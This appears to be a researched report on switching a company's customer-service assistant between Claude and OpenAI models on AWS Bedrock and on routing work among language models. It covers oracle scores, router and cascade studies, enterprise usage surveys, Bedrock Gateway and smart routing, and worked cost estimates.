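Translation software can help, but it may drop parts of a request. Zuplo, a company that sells API management software, offers a gateway that lets programs written in OpenAI's Chat Completions format use Claude on Bedrock. According to Zuplo's *Using Bedrock Mantle*, the gateway drops the settings for tools and output format before passing the request on. An assistant moved this way could still chat with customers but lose the ability to look up a bill.

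Even when the one-line change works, the company has only shown that Astra returns an answer. Much of the work that went into the assistant was fitted to Claude, and the company needs to redo or recheck it:

- Prompts. Programmers usually adjust their instructions after watching a model make mistakes. A line added to stop Claude from giving long explanations might make Astra too curt.
- Tool calls. To look up a bill, the model returns a structured request, such as the name of a billing tool and an account number, and the company's program carries it out. Converse gives both models the same layout for this, but they may choose different tools or fill in the details differently. The costly mistakes are in tools that change something, such as one that issues refunds.
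- Output format. If the program expects an answer with fixed fields, say an amount and a reason code, the programmers need to check that Astra fills them in reliably. The setting that enforces a format also has different names in Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces.
- Refusals. The models may draw the line in different places when, for example, a customer asks for access to a dead parent's account. One might refuse outright where the other asks for documents, and the company has to decide which it wants.
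- Safety tests. Results for Claude say little about whether a customer could talk Astra into an unearned refund or another person's details. The company can keep the same Guardrails, but it should test them again with the new model behind them.

Bedrock makes the trial itself fairly easy. The company can run both models on the same set of old conversations and compare the answers without signing up with a new supplier.

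It also needs a new cost estimate, and comparing list prices won't be enough. The two suppliers' models divide text into tokens differently, so the same conversation can produce different token counts. Both suppliers offer discounts for caching, which stores the unchanging part of a prompt so that the model needn't reprocess it each time. On Bedrock, Claude Sonnet 5 can keep cached text for five minutes or an hour, while Astra's listed prices are for a 30-minute cache. An assistant that gets a question every 20 minutes would keep missing a five-minute cache but benefit from a 30-minute one.

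If each request has 5,000 tokens of fixed instructions, 1,000 tokens of conversation and a 400-token answer, an answer costs 8 cents at Astra's `global.` prices without caching. Once the instructions are cached, reading them costs a tenth of the normal input price, and the total falls to 3.5 cents. But many models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, which suppliers bill as output. If Astra used 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the total would rise to 8.5 cents even with caching. A million answers would then cost $85,000 instead of $35,000, and the company can't know which figure is closer until it measures Astra on its own customers' questions.

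## Is it true that no single model is best?

In tests, no model gives the best answer to every question, and using different models for different tasks can beat using any single model for everything. But the strongest models now have such similar overall scores that price is often the biggest difference between them. Most large companies have at least tried several models, though many seem to do most of their work with one.

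### Different strengths, or good enough?

Borno and Copie both argued for model choice when they spoke to Haranas. Borno's reason was that models have different strengths, and Copie's was that many of them are good enough.

These arguments lead to different advice. If models have different strengths, a company should test several on each of its tasks and expect the best model to vary. If many models are good enough, it should look for the cheapest one that can do the job, and may end up using that model for everything.

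The two claims also need different evidence. To show that models have different strengths, a researcher would need to find that different models do best on different tasks, that their leads are larger than the variation in scores when the same test is repeated, and that the same models lead again on new questions. To show that many models are good enough, the researcher would need to find cheap models doing about as well as expensive ones on the same work. Evidence of customers switching to the cheap ones would also help.

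### The best single model and the oracle

The best single model is the one that scores highest when it answers every question in a test. Researchers compare it with an oracle, an imaginary router (software that chooses which model answers each request) that always makes the best possible choice. A real router can't always do this because it would have to know in advance which model will succeed, so the oracle's score is an upper limit on what a router can achieve.

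Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, define the oracle's score like this:

oracle score = (1/N) × Σₙ maxₗ μₙₗ

Here N is the number of questions, and μₙₗ is how often model l would answer question n correctly if asked many times. We take the highest success rate any model has on each question, then average those rates over all the questions.

Here is an invented example with three models and five questions:

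| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a phone bill | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Summarise a complaint | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fix a program | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Reply in Hindi | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Interpret a contract | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Average** | **0.70** | **0.62** | **0.58** | **0.80** |

Model A is the best single model, at 70%. The oracle scores 80%, and most of its advantage comes from sending the Hindi question to Model B. The oracle still fails the contract question more than half the time, because choosing between models doesn't help much when all of them do poorly on a question.

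The oracle's score counts only correct answers, so it doesn't reflect price. Models A and C are equally good at the summary. If C costs a tenth as much, a company could save money by using it there, and the oracle's score would stay at 80%. A large gap between the oracle and the best single model is evidence for Borno's argument, but having several models can still be useful when the gap is small.

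### Fourteen models and 294 questions

In August 2026, Lee tested fourteen models from seven companies in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Lee gave the models 98 different questions, each in English, Korean and Hindi, for a total of 294. The questions covered seven types of task, from school maths to competitive programming.

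Every model answered every question twice, with its randomness setting at zero. In the main results, Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times. The best single model was Claude Opus 5, which answered 245 questions correctly for $7.69 per run. The oracle answered 274, because another model got 29 of the questions Opus missed right both times. No model got the remaining 20 right twice.

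A simple rule that assigned each type of task its own model was enough for 21 of the 29 questions. Letting the model also depend on the language was enough for two more. Five of the remaining six were programming questions.

Lee then assigned one fixed model to each of the 21 combinations of task and language. Together, the models answered 262 questions correctly, 17 more than Opus, and cost $3.33 per run, less than half Opus's price. The table below shows the assignments. Where a model has a language beside it, the other model handled the remaining languages.

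| Task | Models in Lee's table | Correct out of 42 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Gemini 3.7 Flash; Claude Opus 5 (English) | 40 | $0.081 |
| School maths | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41 | $0.003 |
| Following instructions | Gemini 3.7 Flash; DeepSeek V4 Pro (Korean) | 36 | $0.112 |
| Extracting data from documents | GPT-5.6 Luna | 41 | $0.004 |
| Calling software tools | Gemini 3.7 Flash; DeepSeek V4 Flash (Korean) | 38 | $0.017 |
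| Recognising that no tool fits | DeepSeek V4 Flash; GPT-5.6 Luna (Hindi) | 40 | $0.008 |
| Competitive programming | Grok 4.3; Claude Fable 5 (Korean) | 26 | $3.107 |

The most accurate possible table would have given 268 correct answers. Lee gave up six of them by refusing to pay more for models whose narrow leads did not hold up in both runs. This made sense for Hindi programming, where using Claude Fable 5 instead of Grok 4.3 would have added one correct answer for $3.35. Applying the same rule everywhere else lost the other five and saved less than four cents. Lee still applied it consistently, because making exceptions after seeing the results would have been another way of picking models that had won by luck.

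#### Cheap models that do well

Price, rather than specialist skill, decided most of these choices. Only five of the 21 were the outright top scorer for their combination. Ten tied for the top score and won on price, and the other six were one answer behind a more expensive model. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the fewest correct answers of the fourteen models, at 210, but it took six of the 21 places because it matched or nearly matched much more expensive models on easy tasks. For most of these tasks, Lee's results fit Copie's argument better than Borno's.

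Programming is the main exception. Claude Fable 5 had a three-question lead in Korean programming that held in both runs, and the model accounted for $2.92 of the table's $3.33 cost. A company that doesn't need the extra accuracy could send all its programming questions to Grok 4.3 instead, which would have given 259 correct answers for $0.51.

Gemini 3.7 Flash is the best evidence that cheap models can be good enough. It answered 244 questions correctly, one fewer than Opus, for $0.47, about a sixteenth of the cost. Some of this saving is temporary. OpenRouter, the marketplace Lee used to reach all fourteen models, was listing it at half of Google's current price, and Google plans to double that price on 1 January 2027. Without the discount and after the increase, it would cost four times as much, which is still about a quarter of the cost of Opus.

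PitchBook (2026) argues that a cheaper model can cost more per finished task if it fails more often, because people have to spend time dealing with its failures. In Lee's figures, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 11 cents per run, 36 cents less than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but got 34 fewer questions right. That saves about one cent per extra mistake, so anyone who has to pay staff to fix those mistakes would be better off with Gemini.

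OpenAI's and Anthropic's models together took only six of the 21 places. So Lee's results support offering models from many companies, but they are weaker evidence for the pair that AWS is backing. The two companies' more expensive models scored well, but usually not well enough on these questions to justify the price.

#### Repeating the test

Between the two runs, 221 of the 4,116 scores changed (5.37%), even though Lee had changed nothing. Of these, 115 went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. Programming accounted for 73 of the changes, and maths for only one.

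The changes went both ways, so they partly cancelled out in the totals. Opus, for example, had 11 changes, but its total rose only from 249 correct answers to 252. Still, a company that compares two models in a single run could easily mistake a chance difference of a few questions for a real one.

Lee treats accuracy differences of 5.37% or less as unproven. The fixed table's 17-question lead over Opus is 5.8%, barely above that threshold. This is a rough test because it compares a difference in totals with the rate at which individual answers change, and the estimate of that rate comes from only two runs.

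Which model came first also depended on how Lee scored the answers:

- In the first run alone, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 tied.
- In the second run alone, Opus led by eight questions.
- Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus had the highest accuracy when Lee left out answers that hit the length limit.
- GPT-5.6 Sol led on the English questions, and Gemini 3.7 Flash on the Hindi ones.

Lee tried ten ways of scoring, and five different models came first at least once. By the main rule, six other models finished within nine questions of Opus. "No single model is best" is true here in the sense that the test has no clear winner. This isn't quite what Borno means, because several models could have nearly equal totals whether they are good at different things or the same things.

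#### What the test leaves open

Lee chose the models in the table by their scores on 294 questions, then measured the table on the same questions, leaving none to check whether the choices would work on new ones. This matters because each choice rested on just 14 questions, and with 14 models to choose from, one will often do well by luck.

Suppose all fourteen models were equally good and each had an 85% chance of answering any question correctly. The average model would get about 12 out of 14 questions right. But if their mistakes were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one model got all 14 right and looked like a specialist. Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the effect is probably smaller. Lee calls 262 an upper-bound estimate for this reason, and a company using the table on its own questions should expect to do worse.

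The questions for each type of task all came from one source, so a model that does well on the programming questions may be good at programming in general, or only at the kind of puzzle in that collection. These puzzles date from early 2025, so some models may have been trained on them.

Lee's software automatically marked every answer as right or wrong. That works for sums and code, but it leaves out open-ended writing, summaries and long conversations. The phone company's customer service assistant would do a lot of this work, so Lee's table is a poor guide to choosing its model.

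### The Capability Frontier

In June 2026 Fowler and colleagues published a larger test of 21 models on 16 benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models). The benchmarks covered programming, reasoning, medicine, factual accuracy, following instructions and work by AI agents. The researchers collected ten answers from each model to each question, mainly to avoid overestimating the oracle.

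#### Why an oracle can look too good

The oracle takes the highest score for each question, and a high score is sometimes just luck. In the invented example, the best model for the contract question succeeds only 40% of the time. But if we ask each of the three models once, the chance that at least one gets it right is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6), or 66%. If we credit the oracle whenever any model is right, we count luck as skill at choosing models.

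Over all five questions, an oracle measured this way would score about 90% on average, although its true score is 80%. Its lead over Model A would look like 20 points when it is really 10.

When the models are equally good, Fowler and colleagues show that the overestimate is roughly:

σ × √(2 ln L / G)

L is the number of models, G is the number of answers from each model to each question, and σ measures how much a model's score varies from one answer to the next. Adding models makes the overestimate larger, because there are more chances for one to be lucky. Collecting four times as many answers per question halves the overestimate. The formula is an approximation, and the researchers found that it needs around 50 answers per question to be reliable. They had ten, so they fitted a more flexible curve to their data.

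The correction was small on average, lowering the oracle's accuracy from 89.4% to 88.8%. It was larger on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where its accuracy fell from 53.6% to 49.1%.

#### How much an ideal choice would gain

After the correction, an ideal choice of model made 54% fewer errors than the best model on each benchmark. It could also match that model's accuracy at 85% lower cost.

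The 54% figure overstates the gain. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, so the average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a cut of 36%. Fowler and colleagues got 54% by averaging the percentage cuts in errors on each benchmark, which gives a lot of weight to tests where the best model already made few mistakes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, errors fell from 6% to 1%, a cut of more than 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks on a computer, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 49.0%, which cut errors by 14%.

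The comparison is also strict because it allows a different "best model" on each benchmark. A company that did this would already be choosing its model by type of task, as in Lee's fixed table. The remaining 6.4 points would have to come from choosing a model for each question within a benchmark. That is much harder than looking up "maths" in a table, because the router has to predict which model suits each maths question.

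The study's subtitle has a more dramatic figure, that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The researchers got this figure by assuming that a perfect judge could look at ten answers from every model and pick a correct one for free. Even then, the average cost per question would rise from 17 cents to $9.34. That might be worth paying for a valuable proof or a difficult piece of code that a computer can check, but not for a question about a phone bill.

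Fowler and colleagues also ran simulations that varied how many topics the questions covered. The oracle gained most when the topics were evenly mixed, and very little when nearly all the questions were on one topic. If this holds for real work, a large bank with hundreds of uses for AI has more reason to want several models than a start-up with one product.

All eleven authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that builds routers and benefits if people believe that choosing between models brings large gains. Their correction makes the result less favourable to their business, which is somewhat reassuring. The models are also old. The strongest, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and the pool left out Claude Opus 4.5, which was already available. Newer models could have made the gap smaller or larger, but Lee's gap of 29 questions, nearly 10 percentage points,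 at least suggests that it hasn't disappeared.

#### Is the gap predictable?

Other 2026 studies disagree about how much of the oracle's advantage comes from lasting differences between models. *The Routing Plateau* (2026), by researchers at Rice University and Amazon, found that the oracle beat the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points on five benchmarks. The researchers then had nine models answer 5,000 questions ten times each, and counted a model as correct on a question only if most of its answers were right. The oracle's score stayed close to the 82.7% it reached with single answers, so luck can't explain most of the gap there.

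*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) offers evidence against the claim that no single model is best when the models are closely related. When models received only light additional training, chance alone could reproduce much of the gap between them. Heavier training on different data did produce real specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models differently, so we might expect those models to specialise too, but this result doesn't show how specialised they are.

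In November, *VidRouteBench* (2026) reported almost no predictable specialisation among twelve closed language models on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers. The study mainly covered video generation, where the researchers could predict much better which option suited which request. They think this is because their options included cheap and expensive settings, and the cheap one is good enough for some requests. If so, it may be easier to predict when a cheap model will be good enough than which of two strong models will be better.

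A real gap can also be useless to a buyer. It means that at least one model gives a correct answer, but *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that there may be no way to tell beforehand which model will. How much of the gap real routers recover is a separate question.

### What companies buy

Borno gave no figures, so the evidence on buyers has to come from outside AWS. Several surveys show that using more than one model is common, but they measure different things, and some come from companies with a stake in the answer.

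Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 large companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI. They found that 81% of the companies used three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. The 81% includes companies that were only testing some of the models, so the share that relies on three suppliers may be lower.

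OpenAI still received about 56% of the companies' spending on models. It led in chatbots, searching company knowledge and customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. This fits the idea that models have different strengths, but Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's strongest areas were among the first in which companies adopted AI. Some customers may therefore be using OpenAI's models because they started with them.

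Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses records of real requests from more than a thousand customers instead of asking executives. In early 2026, about 70% of those customers used three or more models, though some may buy all their models from OpenAI. Datadog sells software for monitoring AI systems, which is easier to sell to companies with complicated systems.

Ramp, which provides company payment cards and expense software, measures more directly whether businesses use both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of customers using either company use both. Earlier in the year, Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of all businesses paid for both, up from 8% a year before. The 16% figure is much lower mainly because it includes the many businesses in Ramp's data that pay for neither.

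Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, gives two possible reasons for the growing overlap. Different teams may prefer different tools, in which case companies will probably keep paying for both. Or companies may be trying Anthropic as a second supplier before settling on one, in which case the overlap will shrink. Only the first would support Borno's argument.

#### How much goes to one model

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud to study how companies divided their use between models. On Azure, the share of companies using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But at most of those companies, a single model still accounted for more than 90% of use. The economists think most of them were experimenting with the other models.

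This is the best evidence that companies concentrate on one model, but it probably understates how many use several suppliers. The Azure data stop in June 2025, when OpenAI's were the only widely used models on the service. A company that used GPT on Azure and Claude on AWS would have appeared in the data as using only one model. One of the four economists works at Amazon and two work at Microsoft. Both companies sell access to many models, so if anything they would have preferred a finding that customers use several.

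The OpenRouter data give more support to the idea that models have different strengths. No model led in every category. Google's models led in just over half of them by December 2025, while programmers had mostly preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released a popular coding model. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet took users mainly from older versions and had little effect on other companies' models. We would expect this if customers didn't see Claude as interchangeable with its rivals.

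Users also chose the strongest models for programming and much weaker ones for translation. They paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation, compared with $1.40 for work on search engine rankings. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, though, so large companies may choose differently.

Spending on AI subscriptions and services seems to be even more concentrated by supplier. In *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), the financial technology company Slash reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received nearly 98% of the AI spending that it could identify among its own business customers. Purchases through a cloud company are hard to see in such data because a payment to AWS for Claude looks much like a payment for storage.

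The investors' surveys are a safer guide to how many models companies use than to which model is ahead. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, ranked Anthropic first with 32% of business use, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). Six months later, OpenAI's investor ranked OpenAI first by spending. Both could be right, since the investors asked different companies about different things.

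#### Does price decide?

If Copie were right about most work, we would expect customers to switch quickly to cheaper models, but so far they have done so only in part. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Yet open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, down from 45% in August. Either the benchmarks don't measure differences that matter to customers, or customers care about other things, such as privacy, support and a familiar name.

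Some of Ramp's customers find cheaper Chinese models attractive for specific tasks, but this has not visibly reduced the number using OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Companies may be adding cheap models for simple work and keeping the expensive ones for everything else.

Companies also choose models partly out of habit. In March 2026 the most common model in Datadog's records was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier. Wang and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's customers were keeping older models because they "work well enough". These companies would agree with Copie that a model doesn't have to be the smartest available, but they weren't looking for the best price either, since newer models were often both better and cheaper.

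## Can software choose the right model, and what does it save?

Software can choose between models well enough to save money, mostly by sending easy work to cheap ones. It is much worse at finding the one model that will get a hard question right. In large tests, the best routers were only slightly more accurate than the best single model, and some were less accurate.

### Three methods

The simplest method is a fixed table. A company lists the kinds of work it does, tests several models on a sample of each, and records which model should handle each kind. Its software then looks up the kind of work and calls that model. Lee's assignment of models to 21 combinations of task and language was a table like this. The lookup is easy when each kind of work comes from a different program, such as a billing assistant or a coding tool. If everything arrives through one chat window, something has to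 sort the requests first. A table also treats all requests of one kind alike, so an easy question about a phone bill goes to the same model as a hard one.

A trained router looks at each request and predicts which models will succeed. It works in four steps:

1. The company collects past questions, has every model answer all of them, and marks the answers.
2. A program called an encoder turns each question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions get similar lists.
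3. When a new question comes in, the router estimates each model's chance of answering it correctly. One simple design, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), finds the past questions most like the new one and checks which models got those right.
4. The router weighs each estimate against the model's cost and picks the model with the highest score.

*The Routing Plateau* gives a formula for the last step:

score = (1 − λ) × p − λ × c

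Here p is the model's estimated chance of being right, c is its cost on a common scale, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much cost matters. Suppose a strong model has a 95% chance of answering a billing question correctly and a cost of 1, while a cheap model has a 90% chance and a cost of 0.1. With λ at 0, the router ignores cost and picks the strong model. With λ at 0.2, the strong model scores 0.56 and the cheap one 0.70, so the router picks the cheap one. No router can work out λ by itself, because the right value depends on how much a wrong answer costs the company.

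A cascade tries the cheap model first. A checker, which could be a set of automated tests, a person or another model, then accepts or rejects the answer, and the software passes rejected tasks to a stronger model. Unlike a router, which chooses a model before any answer exists, a cascade can use the cheap model's answer to decide whether the stronger one is needed. But whenever the cheap model fails, the company pays for two attempts and the customer has to wait for both.

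If checking is free, the average cost of a cascade is:

cost = cheap model's cost + (share of tasks passed up × strong model's cost)

When the strong model costs ten times as much as the weak one, the cascade is cheaper than using the strong model for everything as long as it sends fewer than 90% of tasks on to the strong model. When the strong model costs only twice as much, the limit is 50%. Cascades therefore suit pairs of models with very different prices.

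### How accurate are routers?

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. It split the models into a pool of 20 small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, and a pool of 13 flagship models, including GPT-5.

GPT-5 was the best single model in the flagship pool. A router's average accuracy was at best 4% higher in relative terms, so if GPT-5 had scored 70%, the router would have scored about 73%. A router set to save money could instead match GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. These are the best results at two different settings, so a company shouldn't expect to get both at once.

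Several routers did worse than GPT-5 alone. The automatic router from OpenRouter, the marketplace Lee used, did worst, with accuracy 24.7% lower than GPT-5's. It chose from OpenRouter's own list of models, which the researchers couldn't change, and this may partly explain the result. FrugalGPT, a cascade, was among the methods that struggled to save money without losing accuracy. A cascade's performance is limited by its checker, which in practice makes mistakes.

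In the small-model pool, the leading routers scored about the same as each other and only slightly differently from a fixed table that used the best model for each dataset. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that much of what routers learn is broad distinctions, such as that between maths and programming. The researchers filled in the table after seeing the scores, so one made beforehand would do somewhat worse. Even so, a company that already knows what kind of work each of its programs does may get most of the benefit of routing without training a router.

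A long list of models doesn't help much either. Li and colleagues found that the oracle's score rose most as the pool grew from very small to moderate, and that a few well-chosen models could beat a larger random selection. A Bedrock customer would probably do better to test a handful of strong models than to route among more than a hundred.

*The Routing Plateau*, from June 2026, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using the same training and test questions for every method. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, with no significant differences among them. But the best router on each benchmark still trailed the oracle by 10.6 to 29.4 points.

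Plain kNN came within 0.35 points of the top score on all five benchmarks, although many competitors were much more elaborate. The researchers then gave eight router designs about ten times as much training data and larger encoders trained for the task, which together raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average. Companies choosing between commercial routers therefore have reason to doubt any seller that claims a large lead in accuracy.

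### Why does the gap remain?

Most of the gap between the routers and the oracle comes from questions that only a few models can answer. *The Routing Plateau* tested nine models on one benchmark and called a question hard if at most three of them got it right. Hard questions made up 14% of the test but accounted for 65% of the gap. The oracle beat the routers by an average of 66 points on hard questions and 7 points on the rest.

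The routers kept choosing the models that were strongest overall. This is sensible for a router that can't tell the questions apart, but on hard questions the correct answers were spread more evenly across the nine models. Li and colleagues saw the same problem in their pool of 20 small models. On questions that at most three models answered correctly, two of the leading routers picked a correct model less than a quarter of the time. That is only slightly better than choosing at random, which would have worked at most 15% of the time.

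One possible explanation is that the question contains clues that routers have failed to learn, and another is that it contains no such clues. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, published in August 2026, distinguishes between these explanations by examining how well a perfect router could do using only the information available before any model answers.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose two models answer 100 questions about contracts, half of them short and half long:

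| | Model A correct | Model B correct | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short questions | 35 | 20 | 42 |
| 50 long questions | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| **All 100** | **60** | **50** | **80** |

Model A is the best single model, with 60 correct answers, and the oracle gets 80. A router with no useful information can do no better than send every question to A. If it has only the length of each question, the best it can do is send short ones to A and long ones to B, which gives 65 correct answers. One of the models does answer each of the other 15 questions correctly, but the router would need information other than length to know which model to choose.

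In general, the paper defines the best possible accuracy for a router as:

best possible accuracy = average over Z of maxₘ P(model m is right | Z)

Z is the information the router has before it chooses, such as the question's wording or length. P(model m is right | Z) is the model's success rate among all questions with the same Z. The best possible router picks the model with the highest success rate for each Z, while the oracle picks a model that is right on the particular question. The best possible router therefore always scores between the best single model and the oracle.

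The researchers tested eight small models on four standard sets of questions. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, but the best practical router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gap, or between 1.4 and 2.6 points. Each set had 200 or 300 questions, so the router's gain amounted to a handful of answers. After correcting for having picked the best of several routers, they couldn't rule out that the true gain was zero.

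This doesn't prove that the clues are missing, because a router may also fail from too little data or the wrong design, as the paper notes. The models were also tiny by current standards (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), and frontier models may fail in more predictable ways. But *The Routing Plateau* used far more data and many more designs, and its routers also performed well below the oracle. If the wording of a question contained strong clues about which model would succeed, at least one of these methods would probably have found more of them.

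Lee's result looks much better because a simple rule based on the type of task closed most of the gap. Part of the difference is that Lee chose and tested the rule on the same questions. Lee also mixed seven types of task, while *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* measured the gap separately within each set of questions, where knowing the type of task helps little. Both results fit the idea that software can learn which model suits programming but can rarely tell which programming question that model will get wrong.

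Better routers may need more information than the question alone. *The Routing Plateau* suggests also giving a router the beginning of each model's answer. This costs more, because several models have to start answering every request, and it makes the router more like a cascade.

### Routing on Bedrock

AWS has offered a router since before OpenAI's closed models came to Bedrock. According to AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock*, the router predicts how good each model's response to a request will be, then chooses between models in the same family. When it became generally available in April 2025, customers could pick any two models from a family, such as a Claude Haiku and a Claude Sonnet (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing is now generally available*, 2025). In *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing*, AWS advertises savings of up to 30% "without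 compromising on accuracy." The router can't choose between Claude and GPT, because they belong to different families.

On 1 December 2026 AWS announced two new tools at re:Invent. Bedrock Gateway controls who can use which models and how much they can spend. Smart routing chooses a model for each request. Both are in gated preview, so AWS decides which customers can try them.

#### Bedrock Gateway

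Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said some customers had paused promising AI agent projects because they couldn't be confident about costs. A chatbot user asks one question at a time, but an agent can make hundreds of requests during a single task. A trial with a few employees may therefore be a poor guide to the bill when thousands use the agent.

An administrator can use Bedrock Gateway to:

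- choose which models each user or group can use, with identities from AWS's own IAM system or from outside services such as Okta;
- set a budget in dollars for a user, group or application, with a higher limit for a research team, say, than for interns;
- have the gateway send an alert or block further requests as spending approaches the limit.

The gateway checks the budget before a request reaches the model, so it can block spending that a company would otherwise see only on its monthly bill. It also covers models that run outside AWS, including on a company's own machines, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026). This makes it useful to companies that buy from several clouds, but it also puts AWS in the path of requests to its competitors.

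Bedrock Gateway can produce something close to a fixed table. If an administrator gives the accounts department only a cheap model and programmers an expensive one, each group's work goes to its assigned model without software predicting which model will succeed. This may be a large part of what many companies need, because a fixed table came close to matching trained routers in LLMRouterBench.

#### Smart routing

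According to Valora Analitik, smart routing evaluates each request and sends it to the cheapest model that can handle it. In Goldstuck's example, an agent might use an expensive model to diagnose a difficult software problem and a cheaper one to make routine changes to the code. Customers need to make a small change to their programs. Before relying on the tool, they can run it in "shadow mode" to compare its decisions with their real traffic. A company may still have to generate and mark a sample of the cheaper model's answers to find out whether they would have been good enough.

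AWS says early tests show savings of 40% to 50%. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the comparison is with using the most capable model in one family for every request. If the cheap model costs a fifth as much as the strong one and requests are about the same size, sending a random 56% of them to the cheap model would save 45%, so savings of this size don't require very good predictions. The figure means little unless we also know how many answers got worse.

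The comparison also favors the router, since few careful buyers would use the most expensive model for everything. In Lee's test, Gemini 3.7 Flash alone nearly matched Claude Opus 5 and cost far less than the fixed table. For a company considering a router, a better baseline is the cheapest single model that does the job well enough.

It is unclear whether smart routing can choose between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic one. The older tool's design suggests that it can't, as does the fact that AWS measures the saving within one model family, but Valora Analitik's description mentions no such limit. Bedrock Gateway covers several suppliers, but it controls access and spending, so smart routing may not have the same range. I think smart routing most likely moves between stronger and weaker models from one supplier, at least during the preview.

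If so, the savings are a reason to offer several sizes of model, but not evidence that a customer needs both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Routing between suppliers would also be harder. A company would have to test its prompts, tool calls and safety measures with every model the router might choose. Switching mid-task can also waste money, because one model can't use text that another has cached. Suppose an agent has built up 20,000 tokens of history with GPT-6 Astra. Astra can reread the cached history for about 2 cents. The normal input price of Amazon's Ergo is a tenth of Astra's, but Ergo would have to read the history from scratch, which also costs 2 cents. Ergo's output tokens would still be much cheaper, so switching makes sense for a long piece of work but may not for a short one.

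### A cascade from Ergo to Claude Opus

Amazon's test results for Ergo allow an estimate of what a cascade would save. On a software development test called AI SWE, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, according to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run* (2026). Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%, according to Expansión's *Amazon desafía a las IA chinas con un modelo abierto* (2026). Opus cost about $14 per task, about ten times as much as Ergo, and took about 50 minutes, about 3.5 times as long.

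Suppose a company tries Ergo first and has a free, perfect checker. If an Ergo attempt costs 1 unit, an Opus attempt costs 10. Ergo fails 34.6% of the tasks, and the company passes those to Opus:

1 + 0.346 × 10 = 4.46 units per task

This is 55% less than using Opus for everything. The cascade also solves at least 85.3% of the tasks. It keeps all of Ergo's correct answers and sends the other tasks to Opus, so it solves everything Opus would have solved, plus any tasks that only Ergo can solve.

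Now suppose the checker wrongly accepts a fifth of Ergo's failures. The company passes up only 27.7% of tasks, and the cost falls to about 3.8 units. If Opus can solve everything Ergo can, and the checker is no more likely to miss one kind of failure than another, the success rate falls to about 81%:

65.4% + 0.8 × (85.3% − 65.4%) = 81.3%

A worse checker therefore makes the cascade look cheaper. Here, the company would accept wrong work from Ergo on about 7% of all tasks, and fixing that work later could easily cost more than the roughly $1 per task that the cascade saved.

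A checker can also reject correct answers. If it rejected a fifth of Ergo's as well, the company would pay for Opus to redo them. The table compares these cases. The last two rows are based on the assumption that Opus can solve everything Ergo can.

| Method | Cost in units | Approximate cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo only | 1 | $1.41 | 65.4% |
| Opus only | 10 | $14.10 | 85.3% |
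| Ergo first, perfect checker | 4.46 | $6.29 | At least 85.3% |
| Ergo first, checker accepts a fifth of wrong answers | 3.77 | $5.31 | 81.3% |
| Ergo first, checker also rejects a fifth of right answers | 5.08 | $7.16 | 81.3% |

Predicting Ergo's failures in advance would save little more. A perfect router would send 65.4% of tasks to Ergo and the rest straight to Opus, at an average cost of 4.11 units. The perfect cascade costs only 0.35 units more, the cost of Ergo's failed attempts. When the first model is this cheap, a company is usually better off improving its checker than building a better router.

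The cascade is also faster on average, taking about 32 minutes per task compared with 50 for Opus. But a task that Ergo fails takes about 64 minutes in total, so a company with tight deadlines might send urgent work directly to Opus.

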